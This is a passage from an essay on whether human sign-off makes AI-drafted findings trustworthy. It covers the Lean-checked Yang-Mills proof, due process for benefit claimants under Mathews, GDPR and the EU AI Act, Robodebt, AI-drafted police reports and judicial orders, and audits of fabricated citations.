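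Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the researchers checked whether the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They published the code but not the written proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand". In Mirończuk's terms, they had authorial warrant for the match between problem and code, but not for the argument.

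This division of labour makes the permissive view attractive. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) describes formal proofs by AI agents that are too large for any one person to read and check in full. The committee could concentrate on the statement and the definitions behind it and rely on the kernel to check the rest.

Even so, experts disagree about what the proof achieved. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a fierce critic of the announcement, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence. The official problem description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes that kind unless the solver also establishes further properties, which Woit says OpenAI hasn't done. There is some reason to doubt him, since Jaffe sits on the committee and Witten called the proof a very important milestone. Running Lean again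 can't settle the dispute, which is about whether the formal statement expresses the question mathematicians were asking.

The secrecy made this harder to judge. By late November, after considerable criticism, the committee had released the 1,147 pages and further material on related theories, according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, another post by Woit. He dismisses the physics as worthless, but he conceded to a reader that an AI-written mathematics paper contains something worthwhile if it has a Lean-verified proof of something new and important.

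### Publishing what nobody understands yet

Many mathematicians reject the idea that a machine check can replace an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a conference of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists and other scholars, says that responsibility for correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors", as does responsibility for citing earlier work. The declaration welcomes formal proofs where they are feasible but warns about errors in translating between code and human mathematics. When OpenAI says "we take responsibility", the statement falls short of what the declaration asks because no particular person has agreed to anything.

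For one computer scientist's paper, *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The author chose the questions, read and edited the whole main text, reviewed the proofs in the appendix and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. An accompanying file lists where the formal statements differ in form from the text. A named author who does this has checked the two things Lean can't check, the meaning of the statements and the written argument.

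The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel that OpenAI consulted, accepts that laboratories will have results no human has checked in this way. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, recommends one of two routes. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, she should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians always have. If nobody understands it yet, the laboratory takes on extra duties:

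- It should search the literature for related ideas, cite them, and have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional, readable paper.
- It should deposit the work in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls.
- It should name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost.
- It should formalise the proof as far as possible and state clearly what remains unformalised.
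- It should explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve.
- It should help pay for mathematicians to understand the results, without directing their work.

Under the second route, the laboratory is expected to supply the understanding after publication. This is a sensible compromise, since withholding a correct and useful theorem until somebody has mastered a thousand pages would benefit nobody. But there is no deadline for doing so, which makes it easy to put off, and the recommendations aren't binding. AGMAI based them on more than 600 survey replies and says that a clear plurality of respondents supported them. People who answer such a survey probably care more than most, and a plurality may be less than half. AGMAI would also prefer that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether.

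OpenAI followed some of this advice. In October it published summaries of some of the model's reasoning and the number of problems attempted, but withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, and it used its own GitHub repository (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). For its physics and computer science results later that month, it asked outside experts to write the explanations and make sure earlier researchers got credit, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Those experts may well do this better than the company would. But AGMAI had said that the laboratory should search the literature itself before release, and volunteers with a thousand pages to read are a poor substitute for that search.

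### Why mathematicians want more than a verdict

In 1979 DeMillo and Lipton, with Alan Perlis, argued that a proof becomes convincing through a social process. Mathematicians read an argument, criticise it, simplify it and use it in other work, and they come to trust a theorem that survives this. DeMillo and Lipton now apply the argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. They say producing a proof has become almost effortless but reading one takes as long as ever, so a company that publishes hundreds at once is using up other people's time.

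They also doubt that anyone can fix the right definitions in advance. Euler's formula says that the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid satisfy $V-E+F=2$. Euler assumed that solids have no holes, but $V-E+F$ is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians needed another century of counterexamples to work out which solids the formula covers. A proof checker would have accepted a proof about whatever definition Euler typed in, and would not have detected that the definition was too narrow or too broad.

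DeMillo and Lipton go further, claiming that a proof no human can read doesn't function as a proof, because people learn from it only whether the claim was verified. That can still be useful. If a machine shows that a security system can't be broken in a certain way, engineers can rely on the result without reading the proof. DeMillo and Lipton are more persuasive about how mathematics advances, because people can't adapt a technique they can't read. They propose that a company with an important theorem send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain it and take questions. This would test understanding better than any form could, but a society can't hear 722 such talks.

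*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) considers two identical papers, one written without any AI and the other entirely by it. A reader of the first could presume that its author had thought the argument through. A reader of the second can't presume that anyone has, unless someone has since studied the proof and explained it. A Lean check gives her a reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't give her anyone who can answer questions about the proof.

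András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks his colleagues put too much weight on their own part in discovery. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he compares them to cancer researchers who would turn down a cure that AI could find in weeks because they value the long process of finding one themselves. If mathematical problems matter to the public, he argues, the public should welcome the answers, whoever finds them. If they don't, mathematicians have to explain why anyone should pay them to work on such problems.

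Juhász makes a strong argument against banning AI from research, but it gives little support to the view that nobody needs to understand the results. His case depends on a model producing a readable proof that people can study and generalise, and he says the aim is public knowledge and understanding. A cancer drug helps a patient who knows nothing about chemistry, but a theorem in pure mathematics is often useful only to people who understand it. DeMillo and Lipton could agree with much of Juhász's argument, since they don't want to outlaw machine proofs and would accept a useful idea from one after people had examined it.

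### Fields without a proof checker

Software is the closest comparison, because people can prove things about programs too. The project *AutoAssumption*, which uses AI to discover algorithms for machine-learning systems, requires every object in the Lean file to correspond to a definition in a written document, and every definition to transcribe a named part of the code. *AutoAssumption* (2026) warns that if any of these correspondences fails, the proof establishes nothing about the code. A program can therefore crash despite having a valid proof, because the proof describes a slightly different program.

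*KAPPA* (2026) describes tools that AI agents use to check the proofs in statistics papers with Lean. It separates results that Lean confirms exactly as the original paper states them from results that depend on listed assumptions. A third category covers checks that hide an assumption, prove something narrower than the original paper claims, or have no Lean file. The same labels would be useful for findings that nobody can formalise, because a reader could see from them which premises she still has to examine.

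The bridge report shows how much such a check would leave out. Suppose a steel plate is 12 mm thick and has to stay at least 10 mm thick. The survey recorded yearly losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 mm, an average of 0.3 mm. Lean could easily verify that if the plate loses no more than 0.3 mm a year, it will be at least 10.5 mm thick in five years. The theorem is correct, but the bridge may still be unsafe because the plate is already losing 0.5 mm a year, which would leave it 9.5 mm thick after five years. Someone has to look at the yearly figures and see that the assumption is false.

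Computational reliabilism applies more widely than Lean, including to simulations and to models that read surveys, but it supports a different kind of trust. Lean checks each proof, whereas the engineer can't tell from a model's success rate on past surveys whether this survey is an exception. The rate may not even apply if this survey measured rust in an unusual way, and only someone who understands surveys would notice that.

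A proof checker cannot detect omitted evidence. A theorem claims only that its conclusion follows from the stated premises, so it stays true whatever facts its author leaves out. But the finding that a bridge is safe depends on all the relevant evidence, including, for example, a 2023 report on a cracked weld.

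## What is owed to a person judged on a machine-drafted finding

Some findings are about a particular person, such as a finding that she no longer qualifies for a benefit. She may care more about stopping a mistake before she loses her income than about who takes the blame for it. *Due process* is the set of procedures an authority owes her before it decides against her: notice, reasons, a hearing before an impartial decider, and a way to challenge the result.

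Suppose an agency pays a disability benefit to Ruth, a former warehouse worker with a damaged spine. A language model reads her medical file and drafts a finding that she can now do desk work. The draft cites a surgeon's report, but the surgeon wrote only that she could sit for an hour at a time. The draft also omits a later letter from her own doctor, who thinks she is getting worse. An official approves the draft and the payments stop.

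### How a draft can defeat each safeguard

In its notice, the agency should tell Ruth what it is deciding, on what evidence and how. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes older American government computer systems that often failed to give such notice. One benefits program reported "Eligibility Denied" without indicating whether the problem was income, living arrangements or something else. Colorado's system sent some people dozens of contradictory notices. Other systems wrongly identified people as parents who owed child support, and some of those people heard nothing until a court had ruled against them by default.

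A language model is more likely to produce a letter that seems fluent, detailed and complete. Ruth would then have no reason to suspect that the draft ignored her doctor, and she may use her one reply to argue about the surgeon instead.

The agency's reasons should let her see where it went wrong. If the agency misdescribes the surgeon's report, it has still given her a reason, but she can't rebut it without the report itself. In the Colorado and Texas benefits systems that Citron studied, even the staff could not find out which information the program had used, because the designers had left out audit trails.

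At a hearing, Ruth can explain what happens when she sits for two hours. But an officer who presumes that computers are accurate may treat the draft as correct until she proves it wrong, which may require reconstructing the whole assessment. Such an officer isn't impartial in the ordinary sense, but American courts usually disqualify decision-makers for personal connections to the parties, and a preference for computer output is not a personal connection. Replacing the officer would not help much, since the next one probably has the same preference.

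Review can fail because nobody can locate the error. In Citron's example, a woman of sixty loses her flat in Colorado, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but the computer doesn't. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister. The programmers may have wrongly excluded anyone who stays with relatives. Or the result may have depended on whether she was a "beggar", a question built into the software although no federal or state policy required it. Each mistake needs a different correction, and the woman can't tell which one occurred.

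### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

American courts decide how much process to require with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They consider:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much an extra safeguard would probably help;
3. the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

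George Eldridge received disability payments. After he returned a questionnaire, the agency obtained reports from his doctor and an independent consultant, then told him it had tentatively concluded that his disability had ended. He disputed one description of his condition and replied that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency stopped his benefits, and he sued, arguing that he was entitled to a hearing before they ended.

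Eldridge lost. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare. But disability payments don't depend on financial need, so the court thought that stopping them by mistake would usually do less harm. It also thought a medical assessment was easier to document than a welfare decision. Eldridge could see the agency's evidence, learn its tentative reasons and respond in writing before his payments stopped. He could still have a full hearing afterwards and receive the missed payments if he won.

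Ruth's private interest is much like Eldridge's, but the second factor may come out differently. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on doctors' reports being routine and unbiased. In Ruth's case, a machine summarized the surgeon's report for the official, and the summary is wrong. The obvious safeguards are to have the official open each cited report and to send Ruth the evidence with the tentative finding. Neither costs much, and an agency that has saved hours of drafting will find it hard to argue that it can't afford them. An oral hearing before the payments stop would cost far more, and it would add less if the only problem were a misread document. A court could therefore follow *Mathews* in refusing the hearing and still require the agency to let her check the draft.

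Citron objects that the test handles software badly. Richard Posner, a judge known for applying economics to law, read it as a way of minimising the combined cost of wrong decisions and of the procedures that prevent them. On that reading, and much simplified, an expert examination of a system is worth its cost if

$$nL > F,$$

where *n* is the number of wrong decisions it would prevent, *L* is the average loss from each, and *F* is the cost of the examination. Suppose that Ruth's loss is $5,000 and the examination costs $200,000. If a court considers only her case, *n* is 1 and the examination looks absurdly expensive. If the same fault has ended benefits for 100 people, the loss is $500,000 and the examination is a bargain. Ruth can't know *n* before somebody looks, though, so a court that demands proof of a widespread fault first will rarely discover one.

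### What Citron proposed

Lawyers traditionally separate decisions about individuals, which call for a hearing, from general rules, which call for public consultation. Citron argues that automated systems combine the two without providing either safeguard. Colorado's programmers altered more than nine hundred rules when they translated them into code. Each alteration was in effect a new policy that the public had no chance to comment on.

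Her remedies include audit trails showing the facts and rules behind every step, published source code, and tests on difficult hypothetical cases before an agency adopts a system. She would train hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. She would also keep software away from decisions that require discretion, such as whether to excuse a missed deadline because of illness.

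American courts have accepted parts of this argument. In 2017 a federal judge in Houston let teachers pursue a due process claim over secret performance scores, because they could lose their jobs over scores they had no way to verify. European law has gone further towards a general right to an explanation.

Language models have made some of Citron's remedies less useful. Publishing the code could reveal that Colorado's programmers had invented a rule about begging. The code that runs a language model contains no such rule, because the model's behaviour comes from training. Her advice about testing remains much more useful. An agency can give a model a hundred invented medical files, some with a contradictory letter near the end, and count how many of the drafts for those files mention the letter.

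Her limit on automating discretion has become harder to maintain because a language model, unlike older software, can write a sympathetic response to almost any excuse, including one nobody anticipated. But a claimant who pleads for an exception may still want a person to consider it, and a well-written response doesn't show that a person did.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such decisions are unlawful unless a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

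An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to say which factors it had counted or how heavily, citing trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

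The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ would have been left without an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision it had to explain and the bank did not know SCHUFA's method.

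This reasoning depends heavily on the German court's description of what banks do. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that it was less clear whether a score is a decision at all, and that this factual finding settled that question. The ruling therefore doesn't make every score a decision.

It is uncertain whether Article 22 covers Ruth's draft. The main argument that it does is that the draft may determine the outcome at least as firmly as a credit score does. The draft recommends stopping the payments and supplies the justification, so an official can approve it without forming a view. The CJEU also gave "decision" a broad meaning, and warned that organisations could get around Article 22 if the law treated an influential score as only preparation for a decision.

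But the gap in OQ's case arose because two organisations were involved. Ruth's agency has both the draft and the medical file, so it can't blame an outsider for withholding them. Its official is also supposed to read each draft and reject bad ones. European data protection authorities have long said that such involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result.

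A court would probably have to ask what officials at the agency actually do. Suppose they approve 990 of every 1,000 drafts. They may be rubber-stamping, or the drafts may be good. The court couldn't tell which from the approval rate alone, but it would help to know how long officials spend on each file and what they do with drafts that are plainly wrong. If they approve those too, SCHUFA's reasoning should apply, because the official's signature adds no more to the draft than the bank's refusal added to the score. The agency would then need a law authorising automated decisions, with safeguards for Ruth. No ruling described here settles the point.

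### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU clarified the right to an explanation in a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how far a change in the data would have changed the result. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, because she probably couldn't understand it.

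A company can't withhold information from a customer simply by citing trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to know.

A company can test a credit score by changing one figure and calculating the score again. An agency could run a similar test on Ruth's file by adding her doctor's letter and generating another draft. But a model can produce different drafts from the same file, so the agency would have to repeat the test many times to learn what difference the letter made. Asking the model why it reached its conclusion is easier but less reliable, since the answer is also generated text and may not describe the procedure "actually applied".

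The *EU AI Act* adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

Article 86 gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of most listed high-risk systems, so an agency can't avoid it merely by having an official approve each draft. Article 86 fits Ruth's case much better than Article 22 of the GDPR.

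A vendor might argue that a drafting tool falls under an exception in Article 6 of the AI Act. Under that exception, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and only does something like preparatory work for an assessment. But the exception doesn't apply to a system that profiles people, and a program that evaluates Ruth's health and capacity for work probably does. It would also be odd to treat a tool's influence as mere preparation under the AI Act when the CJEU refused to overlook that kind of influence in SCHUFA's case.

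In July 2026, the EU amended the act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponing rules including Article 14 and citing late technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

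Article 86 apparently hasn't been postponed. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, delays only particular parts of the act, and Article 86 isn't among them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) stresses that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. On a literal reading, then, Ruth already has a right to an explanation. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the agency could answer that no system legally has that status yet. The courts may have to decide whether the right has any effect before then.

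### Robodebt

The worst known case of wrongful findings from an automated inference is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and involved no language model. It compared the income that welfare recipients reported to the benefits agency every fortnight with their tax records. Each fortnight's benefit depended on earnings in that fortnight. The tax office usually had only a figure for a longer period, often a year, so the scheme spread that figure evenly across the fortnights.

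Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, his earnings are A$1,000 a fortnight. By that calculation, he appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and must repay money he was entitled to. The average would be about right for someone with a steady wage, but people on benefits often have irregular work.

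The agency wrote to recipients asking them to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the agency could treat the average as their real income. In earlier years, staff had more often asked employers for the facts. The law required the government to prove the debt, but in practice recipients had to disprove it.

Terry Carney, who sat on the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal. Rulings at that level were not public, so other recipients could not easily learn of his reasoning, and the scheme continued. Each claimant could have a fair hearing while the faulty method remained in use, much as Citron had feared when she criticised the focus on single cases.

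In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no proper basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a former student whose tax refund it had taken. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the debt recovery scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned of the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began.

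Putting an official in charge of each Robodebt case would not have been enough, because her approval of the same average would have added no evidence of a debt. She could have helped only by rejecting the inference or asking the employer for fortnightly figures. The same is true of a drafted finding, except that a bad inference may be harder to expose. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough for its victims' lawyers to explain to a judge, whereas a model can surround a bad inference with several paragraphs of plausible explanation.

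### Whose memory a police report records

A police report can lead to a charge, and prosecutors and defence lawyers rely on it when they negotiate a guilty plea. Months later, an officer may reread it before testifying. In 2024 Axon, which makes body cameras, began selling Draft One, a program that turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer fills in the gaps, edits the text and signs it.

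The software works from a recording, which can preserve details an officer forgets. But the microphone doesn't capture a smell of alcohol or a hand moving towards a pocket, and it also picks up sounds that have nothing to do with the incident. When police in Heber City, Utah, tried out report-writing software, a Disney film was playing in the background and the draft recorded that an officer had turned into a frog.

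In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police not to send them AI-written reports for the time being. They were worried by an otherwise excellent draft that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene, partly because an officer could easily miss such a mistake and certify it as true.

The draft may also change what the officer remembers, which is a harder problem. Suppose she reads in the draft that a suspect shouted before he ran. She isn't sure of the order but finds the account plausible and leaves it in. At trial she rereads the report and sincerely testifies that he shouted first. A defence lawyer can ask whether she remembers it, but by then she may not know whether the memory came from the event or from the draft.

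California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, addresses part of this. Police agencies must have a policy requiring any report an officer writes wholly or partly with AI to include a disclosure of that use and the name of the program. The officer must sign the report to verify that she has reviewed it and that its facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on.

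Keeping the AI's draft matters most, because it lets a defence lawyer see whether the officer changed "he ran" to "he fled", or changed nothing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not store original drafts, and quoted an Axon product manager who said this spared customers "disclosure headaches". Even a saved draft doesn't show what the officer would have written without it. An officer could preserve that by recording a short account before opening the draft, but the California law doesn't require it.

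### Orders that two judges withdrew

In July 2025, two federal judges had to withdraw orders that contained errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of a drug company. A lawyer in the case then pointed out that his opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

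Neither judge gave a full explanation until Senator Chuck Grassley asked for one. In letters Grassley published in October, Neals wrote that a law student working for him had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used another AI tool, Perplexity, to help with the draft. Both said their chambers had issued the drafts before the usual checks. Wingate replaced his order with a corrected one, which still blocked the law.

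By then the judiciary had issued interim guidance, dated 31 July 2025. It allows courts to use AI but warns judges and staff not to delegate core judicial functions to it, such as deciding a case. It says users should check everything the tools produce, and it holds both users and those who approve the use accountable for the work. It leaves detailed rules to individual courts. Neals put his ban on AI drafting into writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft, with printed copies of the cases attached.

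These measures should catch false quotations, but they do less to show a party whether the judge would have ruled the same way after reading only the real cases. Wingate may well have had good grounds for his corrected order, but readers who had seen the first version could reasonably suspect that he had kept his ruling and found new reasons for it. Lawyers who file invented cases can be fined or even lose the right to practise, while the usual remedy for a judge's mistake is a correction or an appeal.

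### Whether a human decision-maker cures the defect

The simplest answer to these worries is that a person makes the final decision. Unlike a draft, an official can listen to Ruth and reconsider. But the official's signature doesn't show that the reasons in the letter are the reasons for the decision.

Suppose the official glances at Ruth's file, decides that she is exaggerating and asks a model to draft a justification. A human made the decision, but the letter's reasons about the surgeon's report played no part in it. Or suppose the model drafts both the conclusion and the reasons, and the official accepts the conclusion because most such claims fail. In either case, Ruth could refute every reason in the letter without addressing the official's actual reason for the decision, and the model could draft new reasons in seconds.

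American law partly guards against this. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have generally judged an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, not on better ones its lawyers thought of later. But they seldom investigate whether those grounds were sincere. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court presumed that administrators are people of "conscience and intellectual discipline". Citron, who discusses the case, thought that requiring written explanations would respect this tradition and still counter automation bias, because officers would have to think about what they had relied on. That works only if officers write the explanations themselves, and a model can now write the explanations for them.

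But human officials also rationalise, as Haidt would expect, and one with forty files to clear may write only "insufficient evidence of disability". Comparing a machine's draft with the work of an ideal judge with ample time would be unfair. Unlike the official's stock phrase, a draft that cites page 4 of the surgeon's report gives Ruth something she can look up and refute.

This reply is good but incomplete. Ruth can show that page 4 says something else without knowing what the official was thinking. Fuller reasons, whatever their origin, can also bind the agency if, once she refutes them, it must either restore her payments or start again with fresh notice. If the agency may substitute new reasons whenever the old ones fail, a longer letter only gives her more work.

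Even a sincere and detailed letter would not tell her about evidence the draft left out. She needs the file, and enough time to read it before the payments stop, to find that her doctor's letter is missing from the reasoning. Eldridge had access to his file in 1972, and the court counted that in the government's favour when it decided he could wait for a hearing.

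## Whether human responsibility makes findings more accurate

A signature on a benefit decision or a bridge report shows people whom to ask about it. Supporters of the strict view, and of the view that signers must understand their claims, usually also expect a person who has to answer for a draft to find the mistakes in it. But reviewers may be unable to catch a model's errors, or having to answer for the result may not help them catch more.

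### How many fabricated citations get through

Fabricated citations are the easiest errors to count. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in two large indexes of research and then in Google Scholar. Because every index misses some real works, the audit measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT, rather than counting every unmatched title as a fabrication. By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology archive bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, which holds drafts in social science and law. The audit projected 146,932 fabricated citations across the four collections for 2025.

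A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited PubMed Central for fabricated references and published the results as a letter to *The Lancet*. One in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The two audits differ widely. Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated citations in just over three years of articles, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares them and explains part of the gap. Of 125.6 million references, Topaz's team could verify only the 97.1 million that came with a DOI or PubMed number, which lead directly to a paper's record. A model that invents a paper may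 well leave the number out, so the *Lancet* figure is probably much too low. Zhao's estimate could be too high, because the method would also count real works missing from the indexes if authors had begun to cite more of them.

Computer scientists have mostly audited their own conferences. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, searched for fake citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The Decoder reported the results in *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) covered three language technology conferences and checked every suspicious paper by hand. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used a program called RefChecker and also counted citations that gave a real title but substantially wrong authors. *GhostCite* (2026) covers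 six years of papers on AI and computer security.

| Papers | Who counted | Share with fabricated citations |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | GPTZero | 51 of 4,841 (1.1%), confirmed cases only |
| NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | Russinovich and colleagues | About 5% had at least two likely cases |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024 | Sakai and colleagues | 20 of 7,236 (0.3%) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | Sakai and colleagues | 275 of 10,606 (2.6%) |
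| AI and security conferences 2020–2025 | *GhostCite* | 604 of 56,381 (1.1%), including invalid citations |

GPTZero profits if conferences worry about fabricated citations. Its head told Fortune (2026) that ICLR, another large AI conference, had hired it to check submissions. But GPTZero's figure for NeurIPS is lower than the one from Russinovich's group, which offers its checker for free, so there is no sign that GPTZero inflated the problem.

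A bigger worry is that checking programs raise false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references they had verified by hand. One of them, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 references were bad, it would flag about 97 bad ones and 5,000 good ones. The test used only three documents, so the usual rate of false alarms may be much lower. Still, somebody has to look at what a program flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found that only 30 of 464 suspicious references were provable fabrications.

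Peer review does not reliably stop fabricated citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that three to five experts reviewed each NeurIPS paper in which GPTZero found fabrications. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated citations remained. They also estimate that 78.8% of fabricated citations submitted to arXiv get past its moderators.

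Few reviewers look up references at all, so these figures don't show that reviewers can't spot a fake. About two-thirds of the affected papers in Sakai's audit had only one or two suspicious entries, in lists of typically about 40 references. A reviewer would notice them only if she knew that literature or checked the whole list. Authors have a better opportunity to catch fakes, but 41.5% of the 94 researchers in the *GhostCite* survey said they copied references without checking them, and 44.4% said they did nothing when a reference looked suspicious.

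### Real sources that do not support the claim

Far less is known about unsupported citations, although Zhao and colleagues think they are more common than fabricated ones. Looking up a survey in an index cannot show that it covered only a bridge's northern cables.

People made this kind of error long before language models existed. Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled studies of medical journals in 2025 and estimated that about 17% of citations misreported the source, and about half of those errors were serious. A model that misrepresented one source in ten might therefore do no worse than many human authors, but its output would still be a poor basis for stopping Ruth's benefit.

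Court records give some idea of the mix of errors. The lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated errors, and LawDistrict, which sells legal documents online, published an analysis of 3,609 errors in court cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that 53% were cases that didn't exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. These figures cover only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. A nonexistent case is easier to notice than a misdescribed one, so misdescriptions probably make up a larger share of the errors in filings than these figures suggest.

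Software that searches for documents before it writes should invent fewer sources, but it can still misread the ones it finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools gave answers that were wrong or unsupported by their sources 17% to 33% of the time. In another 2025 study, Kevin Wu and colleagues asked models medical questions and checked each statement against the page it cited. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

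Both teams tested models that are well over a year old, and current ones may do much better. But a lower error rate per answer doesn't guarantee fewer errors in print. Fabricated citations kept rising through 2025, presumably because many more people were using AI products, even as developers were adding search to them.

### What partial checking leaves behind

Suppose a draft has *N* citations and a share *e* of them are wrong. The reviewer opens a share *c* of the sources, chosen without regard to which are wrong, and notices a share *d* of the errors in those she opens. The number of errors left is then, on average,

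$$N\,e\,(1-c\,d).$$

Suppose a report has 60 citations, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the sources she opens. If she opens a third of the sources, the average number of errors falls from 3 to 2.2, and the chance that none remain is about 11%. If she opens every source, the average falls to 0.6, and the chance that none remain rises to about 55%. These inputs are invented, but they show how little a spot check improves the report being checked.

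The formula also shows how a better tool can lead to a worse report. Suppose the engineer opens every source because she distrusts her software. The city then buys a tool that gets only 3% of citations wrong, and she relaxes and opens only a third of the sources. The average number of errors left in the report rises from 0.6 to 1.3.

For fabricated citations, *d* should be close to 1, but for unsupported ones it depends on how well she reads. Having to answer for the report could easily make her open more sources, but it is less clear that it would make her better at reading them. At five minutes each, 60 sources would take five hours, and her manager allows one, so she could not check them all whatever the punishment for errors.

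The formula doesn't cover the 2023 inspection report on the cracked weld, because there is no citation to open. It also doesn't cover faulty inferences, such as the projection from average rust.

### Whether people notice a model's mistakes

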